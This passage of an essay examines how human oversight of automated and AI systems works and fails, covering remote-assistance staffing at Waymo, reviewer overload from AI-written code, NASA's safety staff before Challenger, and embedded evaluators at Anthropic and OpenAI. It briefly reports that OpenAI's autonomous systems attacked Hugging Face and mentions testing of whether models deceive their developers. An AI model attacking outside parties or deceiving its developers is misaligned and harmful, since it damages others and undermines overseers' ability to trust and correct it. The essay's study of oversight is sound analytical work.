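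AI agents could easily produce the same kind of spike, since hundreds of them may run on the same model and meet the same broken website or faulty update at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight saturating faster than people can intervene as a concerning failure in groups of interacting agents. A staffing ratio based on an average day won't prevent that saturation. The employer needs either reserve staff or agents that can stop safely and wait, which a car in a junction may not be able to do.

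Waymo's ratio is also a very poor measure of error detection, because the staff mostly respond to requests from the software. If the software misjudges a situation with high confidence, it may never send a request. The staff can also answer incorrectly. According to federal investigators, a Waymo car in Austin sent a request in January 2026 to check whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on, and a remote worker incorrectly answered no. The car then passed the stopped bus. Hiring more staff would have shortened queues in San Francisco, but it would have helped in Austin only if the worker had been rushing.

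### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Office workers have no equivalent of Waymo's control room, and their employers rarely limit how many AI tools they run. In March 2026, researchers at the Boston Consulting Group published a study of 1,488 workers who used AI. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, by the behavioural scientist Hallsworth, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight had 12% more self-reported mental fatigue, and that productivity seemed to decline once people used four or more AI tools at a time. The researchers called the condition "AI brain fry". People described a fog or a buzzing in the head, and one manager compared it to having a dozen browser tabs open.

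The association could come from the job rather than the oversight, since people who supervise a lot of AI output may have more demanding work or more demanding bosses. The study also relied on workers' self-reports, and using four tools is not the same as overseeing four agents, since someone may switch between four tools all day or leave four agents running until evening. But the result fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding about drones, that much of the problem with adding a vehicle came from losing track of the others. AI use itself does not seem to tire people, since workers who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better.

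Hallsworth contrasts this exhaustion with the opposite problem, in which overseers have so little to do that they stop paying attention. He thinks the same person could experience both on the same day. The two problems need opposite remedies, which makes it hard to set a sensible ratio of systems to overseers. An engineer with twelve agents needs fewer of them, while a compliance officer who approves nearly every transaction may need more varied work rather than a smaller caseload. Hallsworth suggests recommended limits on how many AI systems one person supervises, and protected hours in which people don't oversee AI at all.

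### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software engineers have some of the highest ratios of AI systems to people in office work. At Anthropic, agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked, but the agents spent most of the elapsed time waiting for a person. This suggests that many employees were already running more agents than they could effectively oversee.

The best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from a mid-sized software business. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

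| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

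The falling percentages make the human effort look smaller than it was. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number that human reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, an increase of two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

With these changes, the share of pull requests that developers later reverted fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that quality collapses once reviewers fall behind. But the company was a favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality. As at Anthropic, the revert rate also leaves out problems that nobody has noticed.

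Human review may never have caught many bugs. Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft argued this in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), where only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect. If review caught few bugs, the company lost little protection by cutting it, though it may have lost some of what developers learn from review about their colleagues' code. Alternatively, the software that took over the reviewing may be about as good as people at catching the kind of bug that leads to a revert. The study can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, the company could drop much of its review altogether, but if the second is right, it depends on an automated reviewer that somebody should be testing.

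Other studies of code review suggest that the people who produce the most AI-written code may get the least scrutiny. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use. The share dropped below 30% for developers the paper calls "fleet operators". Others reviewed only about 50% of this group's changes in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap. These developers may have always worked alone, or their colleagues may trust them.

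Trust is a less convincing explanation in open-source projects, where strangers contribute code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although projects normally check newcomers more carefully than their own maintainers.

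The fatigue study and the code study measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A reviewer whose load doubles can work harder and get tired, or can check as much as before and approve the rest without careful checking. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study seem mostly to have done the second. If that is common, a company can double each reviewer's load without exhausting anyone or seeing more reverts, but end up with far more code that no person has read.

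He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review. To set these targets well, a company would need to know how the share of bugs reviewers catch changes with their workload. It could test this by giving similar reviewers 10, 20 or 40 pull requests a week, planting the same bugs in each batch, and removing any bugs the reviewers missed before the code reached customers.

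## Authority and independence inside the organisation

An overseer with a manageable caseload may find a serious fault and still be unable to stop the system. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority but does not define it. The word can mean four things: the *technical means* to stop a system, such as a working off switch; the *formal right* to use it; *protection* from punishment for doing so; and managers who *listen*, which means they look into a warning before carrying on.

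Suppose a bank's AI agents approve refunds overnight. A supervisor can pause them with one click, and the bank's policy allows this whenever something looks wrong. One night she sees several refunds go to the same account and pauses the agents. In the morning her manager restarts them without reading her note, and later marks her down for the lost hours. She was able and allowed to pause the agents, but nobody listened to her reasons or protected her from being penalised, so next time she will probably wait for stronger evidence.

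A manager who punishes an overseer for unnecessary pauses can end up punishing mostly good decisions. Suppose a pause costs a bank $5,000 and a fraud costs it $500,000. The overseer should then pause whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. At a 5% chance, pausing is clearly right, yet 19 out of 20 such pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

### NASA's safety staff before the Challenger accident

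On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program" because in many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

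NASA had built a large safety organisation for the Moon landings. After four test flights it declared the shuttle "operational", and several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganised, apparently because NASA believed routine flights needed less checking. The Commission called this reasoning faulty, since more flights meant more anomalies to track. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. Two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25% of his time and the other for 10%.

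An overseer is independent when the people under scrutiny don't control the overseer's pay, promotion or information. Most of NASA's safety staff lacked this independence. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for launch. An inspector in one of those offices who wanted to hold up work answered to the people whose schedule the delay would disrupt.

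Information about problems also stopped reaching the shuttle programme's managers. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report flight-safety problems and trends to these managers. The head of safety at the Johnson Space Center had submitted the change to streamline the system. The Marshall Space Flight Center sent its monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 to a long list of people, but to nobody in the programme's management.

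Inspectors found one O-ring anomaly in the boosters' main joints in the first nine shuttle flights. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, had one. Marshall's head of reliability and quality said afterwards that once someone assembled the figures, "the data just jumps off the page". That judgement is partly hindsight. If anomalies had occurred at random across the 24 earlier flights, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of so few in the first nine. The counts therefore justified an investigation but proved little.

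The leak test was a better clue. NASA had doubled the test pressure, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Nobody on the safety staff connected the higher pressure with the damage to the rings, and in 1985 managers told NASA's head of space flight that the higher pressure would fix the problem.

After severe O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal finding that justifies not launching, on the next six flights. Its own booster manager waived the constraint each time, and nobody told the managers above him that it existed.

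On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in a teleconference that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. Marshall's managers disputed the warning, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody thought to invite the safety staff to the teleconference, and none of them were on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

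### Launch pressure as a rival explanation

NASA was also trying to fly more often every year. Managers in a hurry might have overruled a safety officer just as they overruled Thiokol's engineers, who knew the boosters better and gave the right warning on the call. This is a good reason not to expect much from adding a safety officer, especially one who reported to Marshall's director of engineering.

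The Commission thought that NASA might have handled the pressure if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Moon programme, but it could not test this. Agreement among later writers adds less support than it appears to. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, points out that journalists and academics relied on the Commission's evidence and mostly confirmed its explanation, which was bad communication.

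In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged O-rings as normal, because every shuttle with damaged rings had returned safely. Safety officers from the same engineering culture might have accepted the damage too. The head of safety helped to cut the flow of problem reports, which fits Vaughan's account better than the idea that managers had silenced the safety officers.

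Launch pressure and weak safety staff are partly connected causes, though, because an organisation in a hurry has a reason to cut the staff who slow it down. A stronger safety office would probably have made the most difference in 1984 and 1985, when someone with time to study the O-rings could have asked for a redesign. By the night of the teleconference, an objector had only hours to persuade managers to call off the launch.

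### What NASA had repaired by 2003

NASA flew 87 more missions before it lost another shuttle. In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch, and on 1 February the damaged shuttle broke up on its way home, killing seven more astronauts.

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's chief and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had created the office without giving it that authority. Safety staff at the centres still depended on the centres and programmes for funding. Safety representatives now attended the important meetings, from which they had previously been absent, but the Board found that they went along with the analysis instead of challenging it.

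While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the wing, and the mission's managers refused. Pressure to launch explains this refusal less well, since the shuttle had already launched and taking pictures would not in itself have delayed another flight. It may still have contributed, because evidence of serious damage would have delayed later missions and NASA had a deadline for the space station.

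The Board also noticed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was to require proof that it was safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the wing had a hole, but they had to prove that need before they could get them.

The Board recommended a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. This authority would have the final say on waivers of technical requirements, so it, rather than the booster manager, would have made a decision like the O-ring waivers.

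### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After an accident, these operators take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the valve had closed, and they cut back the cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them.

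The four kinds of authority describe what an overseer can do before harm occurs, and Elish's idea adds the question of who is blamed afterwards. An employer can take away an overseer's control but leave them formally responsible, because their signature is still on the form. Courts, newspapers and employers may then blame the overseer even if the overseer is not morally responsible. A company that can count on this has less reason to give its overseers real control, and some reason to keep a powerless role that it would otherwise abolish.

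People can also use the idea to excuse too much. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The brief cited court decisions that did not exist, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking them. When the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, the two men stood by the citations and submitted texts of the decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

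Schwartz and LoDuca deserved the blame. ChatGPT's confident answers misled Schwartz somewhat as the indicator light misled the operators, but both lawyers had weeks to look up a handful of cases, knew how to do it, and could have deleted any sentence in the brief. To distinguish a case like theirs from a crumple zone, one has to ask what a competent, attentive person could have done in the same job with the same time and information. The answer can be mixed, as it was for the Uber operator in Tempe, who had a working brake but whose job was badly designed for staying alert.

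### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mostly AI models that were nearly ready for release. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later did the same.

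In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are. The most detailed outside account of the terms is *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI arrangements.

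| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, six people | Four months, six people | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team; excludes customer data, legally privileged material and usually model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
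| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Openness about limits | METR can describe the access it actually got | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

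Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

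Much of the difference is in how freely assessors can talk to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

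An assessor can only request a document they have some reason to think exists. Someone at NASA headquarters in 1985 could have asked Marshall about its launch constraint, but only after hearing of it from somebody at Marshall.

None of the published terms gives an evaluator the means or the formal right to halt a training run or block a release. Transluce comes closest, because it can take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay releases. This route bypasses the managers in charge of the models, much as the Rogers Commission wanted NASA's safety office to bypass the shuttle's managers.

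### What METR's reviews have achieved

METR's main power is to publish, and it has used that power to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For example, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the company apparently listened. But the model was already on the market, and a critical review could not have delayed its release.

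In October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the company's safeguards. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which METR had begun under older terms, but removed nothing from it.

Redactions mattered more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the agreed categories in its October announcement. Its reason was that the information could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, and closer access is bound to turn up more secrets. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)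 had covered four companies and found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text.

METR could at least tell readers that the evidence was missing and still publish its main conclusions about risk. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust, so METR's independence matters more as its access improves.

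Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not seem to need the companies' money. Its published criticism also counts against the idea that these social ties have silenced it.

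Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Ending it after an unwelcome report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, though much less than a law would. METR also risks becoming a crumple zone. If a model it had judged low-risk caused a disaster, people would ask why METR had not stopped it, even though METR never had the power to do so.

### The comparison with bank examiners

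Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks. Both work on the premises and see information that the public can't. But bank examiners work for the government and can demand records by law. The bank can't remove them, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. The examiners' reports normally stay secret, whereas METR can publish its conclusions but can't compel Anthropic to do anything.

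The examiners' legal powers did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his confidential report, which later became public, New York Fed staff he had interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks and did not press their concerns. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

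Examiners also held back with their own bosses. Staff said that they feared contradicting superiors and that the search for consensus watered down criticism. They gave these accounts after a disaster, when people tend to look for somebody to blame, and the accounts cannot show how many bad loans a bolder examiner would have stopped. Still, they are good evidence that people with legal authority may not use it, even leaving aside the revolving door between regulators and banks.

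Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed as an examiner in 2011, worked inside Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She sued, alleging that her superiors had punished her for refusing to change the finding, and the Fed denied the allegation. A court dismissed the case on legal grounds without deciding whether her allegation was true.

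Beim's findings suggest that a legal right of access would solve only part of the problem for evaluators in AI companies. A law could stop a company from expelling evaluators who criticise it, but it could not make them willing to criticise people they see every day. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

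Short assignments may limit such attachments, but six weeks, the length of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, leaves little time to learn how the company works. A longer-serving team needs colleagues outside the company who can challenge its judgments. Anthropic's terms make this difficult because they separate the six METR staff from the rest of METR to protect the company's secrets. The colleagues best placed to notice if the team became too accommodating would not be able to see the evidence.

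## Career paths into and out of oversight

An evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company they hope to work for. Careers also affect oversight much earlier, because people usually learn to check work by doing it in junior jobs, and promotion influences which of them stay.

### Fewer junior jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tracked employment at American firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore

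1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does tasks for its users, and much less where it mostly helps users do them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners. If so, many future checkers will lose the work they would have trained on.

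The gap has widened more slowly than the headlines suggest. On the simpler measure, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, but that figure is not directly comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for each firm's overall fortunes.

Some critics blame the fall in hiring on interest rates, which began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argues that rates poorly explain why hiring fell so much more for beginners. In the August 2026 data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 percentage points. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the pattern in online profiles and job advertisements,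 but remote work explains little of the pattern in the payroll data.

A stronger objection is that differences in education may explain some of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9. In another version of their sample, it shrinks from 19 to 6, which could be chance. They reply that AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in a national survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Exposed occupations had also grown rapidly early in the pandemic, so some of their later decline only reversed that growth.

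Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect. The cause matters less for the supply of checkers than for the debate about AI and jobs. An accounting firm that hires few beginners because of high interest rates will later be as short of experienced reviewers as one that hires few because of AI, though the first firm will probably start hiring again when rates fall.

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use its models. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*), and ten said they were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Anthropic chose the companies for variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*), so the two-thirds figure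 is not an estimate for the whole economy.

One company used an AI agent to check whether documents met its approval rules, and then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Another no longer saw a need for junior analysts once its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. The executives may usually get the right number, but the company will have fewer people who can tell when the number is wrong.

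Other companies moved staff into work that AI had not sped up, such as code review and strategic decisions. So demand for experienced checkers may be rising at some of the firms that have stopped training new ones. Wilmers and colleagues found a similar shift towards senior staff at Anthropic.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers and loses 8 of them a year. If 30% of its juniors eventually reach reviewer level, it needs to hire

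8 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 27 juniors a year

to keep its numbers steady. Suppose also that juniors need five years to qualify. If the firm halves its junior hiring, it will still have 100 reviewers five years later, because the people it hired before the cut keep qualifying. After that, only four qualify each year. The table assumes that 8% of reviewers continue to leave every year.

| Years after the cut | Reviewers if junior hiring is halved | Reviewers if it stops |
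|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 83 | 66 |
| 15 | 72 | 43 |
| 20 | 64 | 29 |

For the first five years the firm saves money with no visible loss. The managers who cut hiring may have left before the harm appears. If their successors restore hiring in year 10, the new juniors still need five years to qualify, so the number of reviewers falls to 72 by year 15 and recovers only to about 81 by year 20.

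The firm has other ways to avoid the shortage. It could train its juniors better, so that 60% of them reach reviewer level, or improve the job so that only four reviewers leave each year. Either change would make up for halving junior hiring. It could also hire reviewers from competitors, though that stops working if the competitors have also cut junior hiring. Hiring more juniors won't help much if they let AI do the tasks they were supposed to learn from.

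The firm may also need far fewer reviewers in ten years, which is a reasonable expectation given how quickly AI has improved. If it has trained too many juniors, it will have wasted some salaries, but it can stop hiring at once. A shortage would take at least five years to fix, and in the meantime the remaining reviewers would have to check more or let more through.

### Missile crews and the perfect score

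Promotion can also give overseers a reason to hide their weaknesses. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly proficiency tests. Some had texted each other the answers, and others had known and kept quiet. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, almost half of the base's launch crews.

Missile crews do a kind of monitoring work. Two officers at a time sat underground on 24-hour shifts, watching over ten missiles and preparing for a launch order. The order never came, so commanders could not judge crews by how well they handled it and relied heavily on test scores and inspections.

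The pass mark was 90%, and most of the cheats could apparently have passed honestly. After visiting the missile bases, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that officers felt they needed 100% because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. Suppose a test has 30 questions and an officer has a 97% chance of getting each one right. The chance of a perfect score is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%,

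and the chance of twelve perfect scores in a row is about 1 in 58,000. Even a very good officer could hardly achieve a perfect year honestly, unless the questions were trivial. A commander who saw a lot of perfect records had good reason to suspect the tests.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFGSC Rolls Out Missileer Cure* reported that the cheating revealed "widespread career malaise" in the missile force. Reviews that year blamed micromanagement, excessive inspections and shortages of staff and equipment. Crews at three bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent to each other by FedEx. Ambitious officers also saw little future in the job. General Stephen Wilson, who had led the command responsible for the missiles, later said morale was low because the country had long failed to value its nuclear force, according to the magazine's *On Nuclear Morale,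 the Proof Will be in the Modernization*.

The Air Force made the tests pass/fail, so an officer no longer gained anything by raising a 95 to a 100. Barksdale Air Force Base's official account of the reforms describes extra pay for selected nuclear jobs and a commitment to fill every post in eight critical specialties. The Pentagon raised the rank of the command's leader from three stars to four. *Nuclear Force Improvements*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that new senior officers tried to return authority to the crews and avoid micromanaging them.

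The missile force also got a proper career path, called "3 + 3". According to Air Force Global Strike Command, officers serve a first three-year tour as deputy crew members, then a second in more senior roles, such as instructor or evaluator. The command modelled the scheme on pilots' careers and expected it to raise experience across the force. Much of the reform came from the crews, who made more than 300 recommendations. The command approved 98% of them.

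Senior officers later declared the changes a success. Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein said things were "so much better now", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, though the command had meanwhile investigated drug use at another missile base. General John Hyten told Congress that the gains in morale would last only if better infrastructure followed. Both generals were responsible for the force they were describing. Outside auditors mostly tracked whether the Pentagon had carried out the reforms. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* gives the status of 247 detailed recommendations in 2020 and again in 2021, seven years after the reviews.

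Completing a recommendation doesn't show that crews notice more faults. The Air Force also changed testing, pay, leadership and careers at about the same time, so even if crews clearly improved, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. The case is much better evidence about what went wrong. If a bank promoted only the loan reviewers who caught every planted error, its reviewers would have the same reason to share answers as the missile crews did.

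Employers may also reward accuracy only when it serves their interests. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* examined promotions at Moody's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay and is paid by those borrowers. Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded its clients. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative had about twice the chance of promotion. An AI company could likewise promote safety staff for accurate judgments but be less likely to promote those who often, and correctly, recommended delaying a release.

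### Two theories of the revolving door

Many overseers eventually leave for the organisations they used to oversee, a pattern known as the revolving door. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), which presents research by the economist Elisabeth Kempf, describes two theories of how this affects their work. Overseers may go easy on a company in return for a job, or they may work harder to show their skill, since companies also want to hire skilled people.

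To test the first theory, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's rating of the future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, since both should improve if the company was getting safer. Before the analysts changed jobs, their ratings of their future employers rose relative to this benchmark and became less informative, judging by how markets assessed the same companies' credit. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

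Kempf's evidence from Moody's supports the second theory. Analysts who later joined investment banks were more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities. On average, they did no worse when they rated securities from their future employers. But ProMarket reports that Kempf found their performance on those securities declined in their last year at Moody's.

The two theories are compatible. Ambition can improve most of an overseer's work and spoil the small part that concerns the next employer. Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 AI models. Without the prospect of a job in the industry, the evaluator would find 60% of serious problems. With it, they find 70% in 18 of the reviews but only 30% in the last two, which cover models from a future employer. If the problems are spread evenly, the overall rate is

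(18 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.30) ÷ 20 = 66%.

The revolving door has improved oversight on average, and banning it would make oversight worse. But an average improvement helps little if one of the last two models is the dangerous one.

A narrower remedy is to review overseers' past work when they join a company they oversaw. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American rating agencies have had to disclose when analysts join companies they helped to rate, and to review the ratings those analysts gave. Analysts can still change jobs, but any favour they did for a future employer is more likely to be discovered.

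Reviewing an overseer's past decisions about the company that hired them isn't enough if they were also lenient towards other companies that might have hired them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. These patents also tended to be of lower quality.

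David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of public CVs to follow people moving between banks and the agencies that supervise them. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues think banks wanted people who understood the rules, which tempts regulators instead to favour complicated rules that make their own expertise more valuable.

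Their data cover staff moves, not decisions about particular banks, so they can't rule out individual favours. They also found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector during booms, and that people, especially the better educated, were staying in regulatory jobs for less time. An agency may therefore lose experienced examiners when banks are taking the most risk. Government AI institutes could have the same problem while AI companies are expanding and can pay much more.

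### Moves between AI companies, evaluators and governments

Public information about moves between AI companies and oversight organisations comes mostly from individual careers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the organisation that became METR. Paul Christiano also worked at OpenAI, then started a research non-profit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's institute, where he became chief scientist. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

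None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. People who have trained large models know where to look for problems, and the institutes could hardly have started without them. But nobody seems to have checked whether evaluators judge their future employers differently from other companies, as Cornaggia and colleagues did for credit analysts.

Former employees may also have financial ties to the company they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, OpenAI said it would not take back the shares and released most former employees from the agreements. Such agreements could have stopped the people best qualified to become outside evaluators from criticising the company.

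Leniency toward future employers is harder to detect in AI than in finance because there are so few leading AI companies. A credit analyst rates many companies and will probably never work for most of them, whereas someone who evaluates the most advanced AI models may see every developer as a possible employer. If that evaluator were lenient toward all the developers, comparing their treatment of the one that later hired them with their treatment of the others would not reveal it.

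Reviewing a former overseer's judgments would also be difficult. A rating agency keeps its analysts' files and can reopen them after an analyst leaves. The METR team at Anthropic, however, works with evidence that is mostly confidential and belongs to the company. If a team member later took a job at Anthropic, anyone re-examining that person's judgments would probably need the company's permission to see the evidence behind them.

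## Monitoring jobs that kept their standing, and proposals for AI

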